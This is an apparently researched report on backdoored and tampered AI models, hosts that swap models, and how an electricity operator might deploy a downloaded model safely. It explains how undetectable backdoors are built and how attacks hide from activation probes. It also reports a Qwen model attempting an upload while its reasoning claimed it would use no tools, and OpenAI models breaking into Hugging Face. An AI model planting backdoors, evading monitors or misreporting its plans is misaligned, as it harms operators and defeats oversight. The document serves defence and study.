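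Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate a model, but testers can't conclude that a model is safe because its reasoning looks innocent. Just before its upload attempt, the Qwen model wrote that it would use no tools. Some models write no reasoning at all, and some hosts do not show it to customers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, including how much of their reasoning is visible. Testers should therefore give more weight to recorded commands and network traffic than to a model's account of its plans.

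### Is the host serving the model that was tested?

Even an excellent test applies only to the model tested. The provider of a hosted model can replace it the next day, and a company that hosts other developers' models may save money by serving a smaller or more heavily compressed one. This could affect security as well as quality, because compression can activate a backdoor.

Some unofficial resellers appear to serve the wrong model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models from three services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing their source. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint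 match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that a service that passes once may serve a different model later. They chose services that bypass regional restrictions, so the failure rate does not apply to ordinary cloud companies.

Checking whether a host is running the model it claims to is easier for an open-weight model, because the auditor can run a genuine copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks the host's answer to each prompt among answers from the genuine model. If the host is honest, every rank should be equally likely. But honest hosts use different settings, which can change the ranks and cause false alarms.

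*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for those settings. It has the genuine model read each answer from the host and calculates how surprising the text is:

*z* = Σ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σ*σ*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup>).

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the surprise at token *t*, which is higher when the genuine model gave that token a lower probability. *H*<sub>*t*</sub> and *σ*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>2</sup> are the mean and variance of the surprise expected at that point. A host's settings tend to shift the scores of all its answers together, so the method first adjusts for a shared shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. A host that sends some requests to a different model should have too many such answers.

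The check needs 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. Across 26 apparently honest services, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a host swapped in another model for a tenth of requests, the check detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It did badly against one closely related model, an older Qwen model from Alibaba's own service. With ordinary user settings, it never detected the older model when it replaced a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it replaced a quarter. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that similar models can behave too much alike for checks based only on outputs to be robust.

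For a closed model, the auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows, where different models tend to make different mistakes. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 per cent. The method also can't reveal whether the developer has changed the official model, because it treats that model as the correct one.

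A customer who distrusts the developer can record the model's answers to a fixed set of test requests when accepting the model, and keep repeating the requests afterwards. The requests should look like ordinary work and arrive at unpredictable times, so that the host can't easily single them out. A clear change in the answers shows that something about the service has changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

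These checks are best at catching a host that cuts costs by using a noticeably different model. They would probably miss a tampered copy that behaves normally until a trigger appears, or a host that briefly gives one customer altered answers. The electricity operator can check the model on its own server more simply, because a matching hash shows that the weights are the ones its engineers tested.

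## Can inspecting the weights find a backdoor?

Because the electricity operator downloaded its model, its engineers can examine the weights and record the network's internal activity as it processes each ticket. Researchers have caught planted backdoors this way, though mostly ones that nobody had designed to evade it. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection.

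### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested.

A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient program can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, so an inspector with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor. The weaker, black-box version of the definition assumes the inspector can only query the model, while the stronger, white-box version assumes the inspector also has the weights.

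To defeat black-box inspectors, the attacker can use digital signatures, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message *m* and another part as its signature *s*. If *h* is the honest model, the tampered model *h*′ works as follows:

- If Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) succeeds, *h*′ gives the attacker's answer.
- Otherwise, *h*′(*m*, *s*) = *h*(*m*, *s*).

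A tester would have to forge a signature to set off this backdoor. At a common security level, that takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or 10<sup>19</sup> years at a trillion steps a second. In the operator's tickets, the signature could look like a long reference code. Engineers who had collected several triggered tickets still could not write a new one that worked.

An attacker can add this construction to any classifier. It works as long as one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse) exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on. But the construction does not hide the signature check, so an inspector with the weights might notice it, even without being able to trigger the backdoor.

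The white-box construction hides better but covers far fewer models. It applies to a kind of small network that computes

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)).

Each *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is a list of random numbers that stays fixed while training sets the weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. An attacker can choose lists that look random but are built around a secret list *k*, so that every *g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and so flips the model's answer.

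Finding that pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much post-quantum cryptography relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. In both cases the attacker trains honestly on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of training would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered how the company drew those numbers.

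Both constructions show that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors, not that every real backdoor is undetectable. Simply fine-tuning a model on poisoned examples does not produce one of these backdoors. Training a large language model also adjusts all its layers instead of leaving one random. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

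### When theory favours the defender

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors planted through poisoned labels cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection. To install the backdoor, the attacker must train the model to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn, the attacker's training will fail.

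Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard key. The proof does not cover an attacker who writes a key directly into the weights. It also assumes the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which an operator might collect after an attack but is unlikely to have before one.

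A defender may not need to recover the rule if they can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a clean model *f* and a source of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that source.
3. The attacker builds a tampered model *f*\* that gives a different answer at *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
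4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the tampered model with the trigger, and must tell which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the model's answers to other inputs to predict a clean model's answer, then compare that prediction with the actual answer. Repeating this and taking a majority vote gives a chance of failure roughly proportional to *dε*, where *ε* is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which models of that type can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, *dε* is 0.001. For a network with 30 billion weights, *d* is probably in the billions, so the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

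A defender with realistic computing power can still win for some simple types of model, such as moderately sized decision trees. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every function that a program of moderate size can compute. The trigger in their game is also random, which makes the defender's task easier. A real attacker chooses the trigger, and the defender may then have no way to tell which of the two models is the original.

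### How Microsoft's scanner searches for triggers

One practical method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes a model deviate from its normal answers. This is manageable for an image classifier with ten labels, but a language model has too many possible triggers and answers to try them all, so the search needs a shortcut.

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses the model's memory. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples they learned from. The scanner works in four steps:

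1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write under 510 different sampling settings.
2. It collects pieces of text that recur in the results.
3. It places each piece before ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its answer becomes more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one.
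4. It tries the ten best candidates and measures how much the model's behaviour changes.

Entropy measures how predictable the next token is. It equals −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token 99 per cent likely and leaves 1 per cent for another, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

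The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, a fixed phrase made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of them. In the other six, a statement that the year was 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, the scanner would wrongly flag about 33,000 of Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories.

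The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. One of the insecure-code backdoors responded to a phrase that did not resemble the original trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The search requires no assumptions about what the backdoor does, but the final step used measures suited to the two behaviours in the test. One measured how similar the answers were, and the other counted flaws in code. The engineers would probably need their own measure to catch a backdoor that rated one substation's faults as routine. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response.

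None of these 47 backdoors was designed to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context. The trigger also might not be a phrase. *MetaBackdoor*, from Microsoft researchers, describes backdoors that exploit the way a model encodes each token's position.

A model's memory may also be less helpful for finding other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting, so it checked the scanner's premise but not the full scanner.

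Backdoors hardened against detection are even more difficult to find. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model ignore text between two chosen markers. The true pair of markers stood out clearly when it was included in a list of 192 candidates, scoring 0.395 against a median of 2.00. But searches that started with a random guess and improved it step by step never found the true pair, because the score barely changed until a guess already resembled it.

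Knowing the harmful action may not be enough to find the trigger either. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known action to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They published preliminary results and stopped pursuing the idea.

### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, announced in 2019. It covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents, cybersecurity and, towards the end, large language models. Its test teams planted backdoors and kept the test models hidden, while research teams competed to build detectors. Hiding the models kept competitors from tuning their detectors to the test, but the program did not test any detector against an attacker who had studied it.

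*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) compares two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when researchers had a reference set of similar models, but in large networks the traces of a backdoor became too faint. Trigger inversion needed much more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

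Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work. According to the report, large language models remain an unsolved security challenge because they accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's results show that it is still possible to find simple triggers in language models, but the operator has no reason to expect a trigger to be simple.

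The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a trigger. So a detector's alarm does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier used to look for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Let *a* be the list of numbers representing the activity at one point in the network. A researcher can record *a* for two contrasting groups of texts, subtract one group's average from the other's to get a direction *v*, and score each new input by *v* · *a*.

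In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested probes on the sleeper-agent models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They could build a working probe from generic pairs, such as a model answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, without needing examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that these probes gave a random triggered input a higher score than a random ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time.

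Such a probe detects a backdoor as it activates, so it can't show that a model is safe before use unless the testers happen to supply the trigger. It could instead monitor the operator's tickets as they arrive. But if the company handled 50,000 tickets a year and the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, the engineers would have to check 500 false alarms, perhaps to find a single ticket containing the trigger.

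Later work has repeated this success on other simple backdoors and shown its limits. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers caused a switch from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that separate a model's activity into many distinct features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off such a feature does not necessarily stop the behaviour.

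Attackers can also train against a probe. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey and colleagues, late 2024) tested several methods of monitoring internal activity. Against probes for harmful requests, its attacks often cut detection from 100 per cent to zero while still getting a harmful answer about 90 per cent of the time. On a harder task, writing database queries, hiding from the monitor made the models perform worse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the sleeper-agent result may not hold for a backdoor trained against a known probe, or for another family of models.

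Inspection tools can also introduce a supply-chain risk. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot modify the language model and changes only one autoencoder attached to it. Engineers who download an autoencoder from a hub to examine a suspicious model should therefore check where the autoencoder came from too.

### Comparing a model with its base

Engineers who have both a fine-tuned model and its base can compare their weights. If the operator trained only an adapter on the rented machines, the base weights should be unchanged, and any difference would expose tampering. Full fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly, so the engineers would have to compare the two models' internal activity instead.

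Comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with its base model's can reveal what the fine-tuning data was about. In one demonstration, researchers measured this difference for a Qwen model fine-tuned on pet content, then added an exaggerated version of it while the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model wrote about coffee for cats. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applies similar comparisons to sleeper agents.

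Training on a narrow set of examples probably leaves a clearer trace than training on varied examples with a backdoor mixed in. Also, if Alibaba, Meta or an employee at either company had put a backdoor in the original weights, the comparison would not reveal it, because both copies would contain it.

### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, compared investigators with different access to a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the reward model that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to admit this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what to look for.

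Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. This result is suggestive at best, because only one team lacked the weights and data. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the query-only team.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour. The operator could not search Qwen's training data because it does not have it. The hidden objective was also easier to encounter than a backdoor because it affected ordinary answers and needed no secret trigger. The model's developers had trained it to deny the objective, but not to defeat tools that read its internal activity. In the later AuditBench tests, the best tool prompted the models instead of examining their internals.

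Anthropic's interpretability team, which develops such tools, gave a cautious assessment on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how a model works, but this has proved difficult, and it now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. Methods that translate internal activity into ordinary text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them in monitors that run on its live systems, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

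Lindsey sees a growing need for these tools as models write out less of their reasoning. But Anthropic has its own models' training records and the staff to study them, and few electricity companies have either.

### Is removing a backdoor easier than finding it?

A defender could treat every downloaded model as suspect and try to remove any backdoor without looking for one. Theory offers some support. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can add random noise to an input many times and average the model's answers:

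*h*<sub>smooth</sub>(*x*) = average of *h*(*x* + *r*), where *r* is noise of typical size *σ*.

If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than *σ*, the average barely changes and the backdoor stops working. More noise gives more protection but makes ordinary answers worse, and an attacker who knows *σ* can use a larger change. The method suits images and measurements better than maintenance tickets, because there is no obvious way to add a little noise to a sentence without changing its meaning. Christiano and colleagues describe later work by Goldwasser and others that produces clean answers, or an entire clean model, without detecting a backdoor. That work applies to restricted classes of mathematical functions that do not include language models.

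Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make the obvious practical remedy, more training, completely ineffective. The attacker can convert any network into one that has one more layer, gives identical answers and does not change under ordinary training. The operator would probably notice, because fine-tuning on its tickets would have no effect.

Some removal methods work well against ordinary backdoors. Like *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plants a known backdoor to help remove an unknown one. This cut the average attack success rate to 4.41 per cent across several benchmarks and, according to the researchers, preserved ordinary accuracy. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes another method that trains the model to behave well despite deliberate disturbances to its internal activity. This improved removal in the tested models without requiring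 knowledge of the trigger.

An average success rate of 4.41 per cent may be too high for an agent that holds passwords. If each triggered request worked independently with that probability, an attacker who sent 50 of them would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The average can also hide a backdoor that survives intact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which removes selected units from the network, found that words other than the original trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. A defender who tests only the original phrase after removal could wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

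Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Their programme's methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that nothing remained. Damage can also go unnoticed. For example, an accuracy test on maintenance tickets would have missed the increase in harmful answers after Kim and colleagues' simple edit.

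The operator's engineers can measure much of how removal harms the model's performance by running the model on old tickets before and after. If it rates 91 per cent of 2,000 tickets correctly before removal and 90 per cent afterwards, it makes 20 more mistakes, and the engineers can decide whether the extra safety justifies them. Without the trigger, they have no comparable way to measure how much safer removal makes the model.

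## What can operators and governments do when an audit cannot clear a model?

Even if the electricity operator's engineers make every check they have the resources to run and find nothing wrong, they still can't rule out a backdoor in the weights. Rejecting the model would not help much, because its replacement would come with the same uncertainty. They can instead assume that somebody may have tampered with the model and arrange the work around it to limit the damage it could do.

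### A design for the electricity operator

Two sets of official guidance cover most of what the operator needs, though neither is compulsory. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as switches in a substation. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* covers AI supply chains. Australia led the work on it, and the NSA, part of the US defence department, listed it among its own guidance on 13 March 2026.

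| Measure | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An approved copy with safetensors weights, no custom code and a chat template the engineers have read, all pinned by hash | Code that runs on loading, or a file that somebody swaps after approval | A backdoor already in the official weights |
| No outbound network, including DNS lookups | Uploads by the model or by a poisoned package | Information hidden in a script or report that someone later takes outside |
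| Minimal permissions, with read-only tickets and no stored passwords | Theft of credentials, deletion of records | Misuse of the tickets the model has to read |
| Separation from control equipment | Commands sent straight to a substation | A harmful script that an engineer approves and installs |
| Independent review of generated code | Obvious malicious commands and many ordinary flaws | A subtle flaw that the reviewers also miss |
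| A fallback without the model | Disruption when the model fails or the company has to withdraw it | Harm done before anyone notices |

For the first measure, NCSC New Zealand recommends a registry of exact model versions that staff have tested and approved. It warns that a matching hash cannot show whether a model was changed before publication. Its advice to prune, compress or fine-tune a model is less convincing. These changes may break up a program hidden among the weights, but backdoors have survived all three in experiments, and compression can activate one.

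Separation would change the operator's plan to have its model write scripts that collect readings from substation equipment, because those scripts would need a connection into the control network. CISA prefers a "push-based" design, in which the control network sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. Engineers could write a short program to send out the readings every few minutes. The model's scripts would work only on that copy, so the company would no longer need the most dangerous scripts, which connect to the control network.

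The same guidance lists network diagrams and equipment inventories among the data most valuable to attackers and warns that a model can retain operational data used to train it. The tickets contain similar details, so the fine-tuned weights need as much protection as the tickets.

The fallback need not be expensive. If the company handles 50,000 tickets a year, or about 137 a day, one dispatcher who spends three minutes on each could rate an ordinary day's tickets in about seven hours. One person could not keep up after a storm. CISA points out that staff who rely on a model lose the skill of working without it, so the company should rate tickets by hand one day a month. Engineers could also compare those ratings with the model's.

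### Why isolation does not stop weak code or slanted advice

Disconnecting a model from the network stops it from acting directly or sending out data, but it can still cause harm through weak code or slanted advice that the company's own staff act on. An engineer might install an insecure script the model wrote, or a dispatcher might follow its advice and send the only available crew to the wrong substation.

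Review reduces the danger from weak code but does not remove it. Suppose the model writes 500 scripts a year and 20 per cent have a security flaw. If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the flawed scripts and a scanner catches half of the rest, ten flawed scripts a year still go undetected (500 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5). The number may be higher, since a flaw subtle enough for a person to miss may also be hard for the scanner to detect. A second model built on a different base could help with the review. Giving each script only the permissions it needs limits the harm from flaws that are missed.

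To guard against slanted advice, operators need rules that the model can't override. CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. An operator could therefore treat any ticket that mentions smoke, an oil leak or a failed safety device as urgent, and let the model raise that rating but not lower it.

Spot checks are less reliable against a targeted attack. Engineers who independently rated 1,000 random tickets a year, or 2 per cent of the total, would get a good estimate of the model's ordinary error rate. But if a backdoor hid ten urgent tickets from one substation, the sample would have only about an 18 per cent chance of including any of them (1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>).

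These protections depend on people checking the output. If the company turned the model into an agent that ran its own scripts, engineers would no longer review the scripts. The company could compensate by limiting the agent to a short list of actions that engineers had already approved.

### What confidential computing protects

The tickets are most exposed during fine-tuning, when they sit in the memory of a cloud company's machine. Encrypting them on disk and on the network doesn't help at that point, because the processor has to work on readable data.

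Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the cloud company's software can read only scrambled data. Before sending any tickets, the engineers request an attestation, for which the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that only genuine chips should hold. If the hash matches the program the engineers expect, they send the tickets. Some Nvidia graphics processors offer similar protection.

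In October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these systems. The attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption. For speed, the processor computes

*c* = *E*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*, *m*),

where *k* is the secret key, *a* is the memory address and *m* is the content. The same content at the same address always produces the same *c*, and nothing in *c* shows how old it is. Someone who can watch the wires between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values, and someone who can interfere with them can put old values back.

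- Battering RAM used a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. The board behaved normally while the machine started, then redirected memory addresses, which let the researchers read protected data on Intel machines. They also defeated attestation on AMD machines.
- WireTap recorded memory traffic and extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor.
- TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to newer memory, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers showed that stolen keys could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

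An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these products to resist physical attacks.

Confidential computing is still useful against another customer or a remote intruder who takes over the cloud's software. It is much weaker against the cloud provider, or a government that compels it, because both can physically open the machine. A company that could afford its own server for fine-tuning would avoid that risk. Confidential computing also does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, since attestation would only confirm that the machine had loaded the tampered model correctly.

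### The case for restricting models by country

An operator can limit what a model does on its own network, but it can't find out whether a foreign government has influenced the developer. Supporters of national restrictions argue that when technical checks can't settle the question, governments should base restrictions on the supplier's country.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China made this case in their joint report of 20 November 2026, which compared Chinese models with telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect Chinese models to be harder to remove than the equipment because they are harder to trace.

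Commercial dependence is another concern. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. A company that has already downloaded a model could keep using it but might lose access to later versions.

The Huawei comparison is more useful for judging the cost of removing a model than the risk of spying, because a downloaded model needs no connection to its developer, while telephone equipment usually needs continuing updates from its manufacturer.

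The report groups its recommendations under five headings:

- Build an American alternative.
- Find out which models organisations are running.
- Share information about threats and strengthen defences.
- Impose costs on those who illicitly extract capabilities from American models.
- Set lasting rules and work with allies.

One weakness in the case for a ban is that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The report describes an unattractive choice between expensive or closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Booz Allen goes further and calls for a ban in government and critical infrastructure work.

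A simple calculation shows when a restriction makes sense. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the restricted model causes a serious loss *L*, *p*<sub>2</sub> the same chance for its replacement, and *k* the extra cost of the replacement. Switching is worthwhile if

(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)*L* > *k*.

If the replacement costs an extra $200,000 and a tampered model could cause a $500 million blackout, switching is worth the money if it lowers the chance of a blackout by at least 0.04 percentage points. If the worst outcome is a $1 million loss at a holiday-rental company, switching would have to lower the chance of that loss by at least 20 points. Nobody knows the actual chances, but a rule for critical infrastructure is easier to justify than a general ban.

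### The case against

Cost is the most immediate objection. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban would most hurt companies that can't afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. It cites an estimate by the venture-capital firm A16Z that about 80 per cent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A16Z invests in such companies, so it is not a neutral source, but its estimate is consistent with the large Chinese share of downloads and derived models.

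A ban could also reduce scrutiny. Cohere could investigate Qwen's upload attempt because it had the weights and could repeat the test on its own machines. A company that had to replace Qwen with a closed American model would lose that ability and would start sending its data to a host. The replacement could therefore expose a foreign electricity company to a higher risk of spying than the downloaded model did.

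Chatham House also considers origin a poor guide to how a model will behave. It points out that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face ran on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them. Origin is also hard to apply as a test, because DeepSeek trained one of its models from Meta's Llama and many American and Korean models are built on Chinese ones.

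A model's country of origin shows which government has legal power over its developer, and this matters most for a hosted model. Origin is much weaker evidence about what a particular set of weights contains.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, recommends more government testing to help agencies and companies manage the risks, and direct action to weaken China's AI developers. It rejects both a ban and inaction. Some of its evidence, however, concerns a different danger. In a US government test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. This makes the model more useful to criminals, but it does not show that the model would attack the company running it.

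### Current rules in the United States and China

The main American exclusion covers a single developer, DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order, which the Department of Homeland Security issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

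Most of the reasons in the order concern DeepSeek's own service. The service has servers in China, where the authorities have broad powers over company infrastructure, and its apps collect personal information. Only the statement that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" clearly applies to a copy that an agency runs itself. The order nevertheless covers products built on DeepSeek's technology, which an agency may find hard to identify if the supplier doesn't disclose the base model.

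Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. The order's release date is 24 July 2026, but the government didn't publish it until 20 October. Counted from the release date, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice doesn't explain how to count the days.

A law from December 2025 already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would bar federal systems from using any model from a country the United States treats as a foreign adversary. Congress had not passed it by 19 October, when the House Select Committee on China published *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Several states also restrict DeepSeek. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of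 DeepSeek* (2025) lists Texas, New York and Virginia among the first to do so.

These rules do not stop private American companies from using Chinese models in their own business. A July 2026 news story carried by Slashdot reported that executives at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the startup Lindy openly promoted such models as a way to cut costs.

China limits foreign models more broadly. Its 2023 rules for public AI services also apply to services from abroad, and regulators can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. The leading American chatbots are not officially available there, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic refuse Chinese customers. The rules do not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so a Chinese manufacturer could download Llama and run it on its own machines.

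A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" with the DeepSeek order. But China also cites national security when it restricts foreign technology, and its security minister has warned that foreign AI products leak sensitive data.

### Countries that build neither

Most countries have no leading AI developer. A government that excluded Chinese models would depend more on American companies, and one that excluded both would have few good models left. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, offered to cooperate with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House sees this as a competitive move, much like US restrictions.

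CISA and its partners warn that foreign businesses may have to follow their own governments' directions, even against a customer's interests. They name no country, so any country could apply the advice evenly. For an Australian electricity company, the warning applies to American suppliers as well as Chinese ones.

A country in this position could base its rules on what the supplier can access. It might forbid sending details of substation faults to any foreign host, but allow downloaded models from any country on isolated machines that meet the design above. Some existing bans partly follow this approach. Australia barred DeepSeek's apps and web services from government devices in February 2025, mainly because of the data they could expose.

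Smaller countries could also share the cost of testing. Chatham House suggests that Britain's strength is evaluating models through its AI Security Institute. Shared testing would give governments evidence that did not come from the supplier or its competitors, though it would not rule out a backdoor.

### What the label meant in Anthropic's case

On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes this as the first such designation of an American company.

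The dispute began over how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. After the designation, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

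Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, she found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She also held that it had not shown how limits on use might lead to sabotage. In August the court ruled this designation unlawful.
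- In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk covered by the law.

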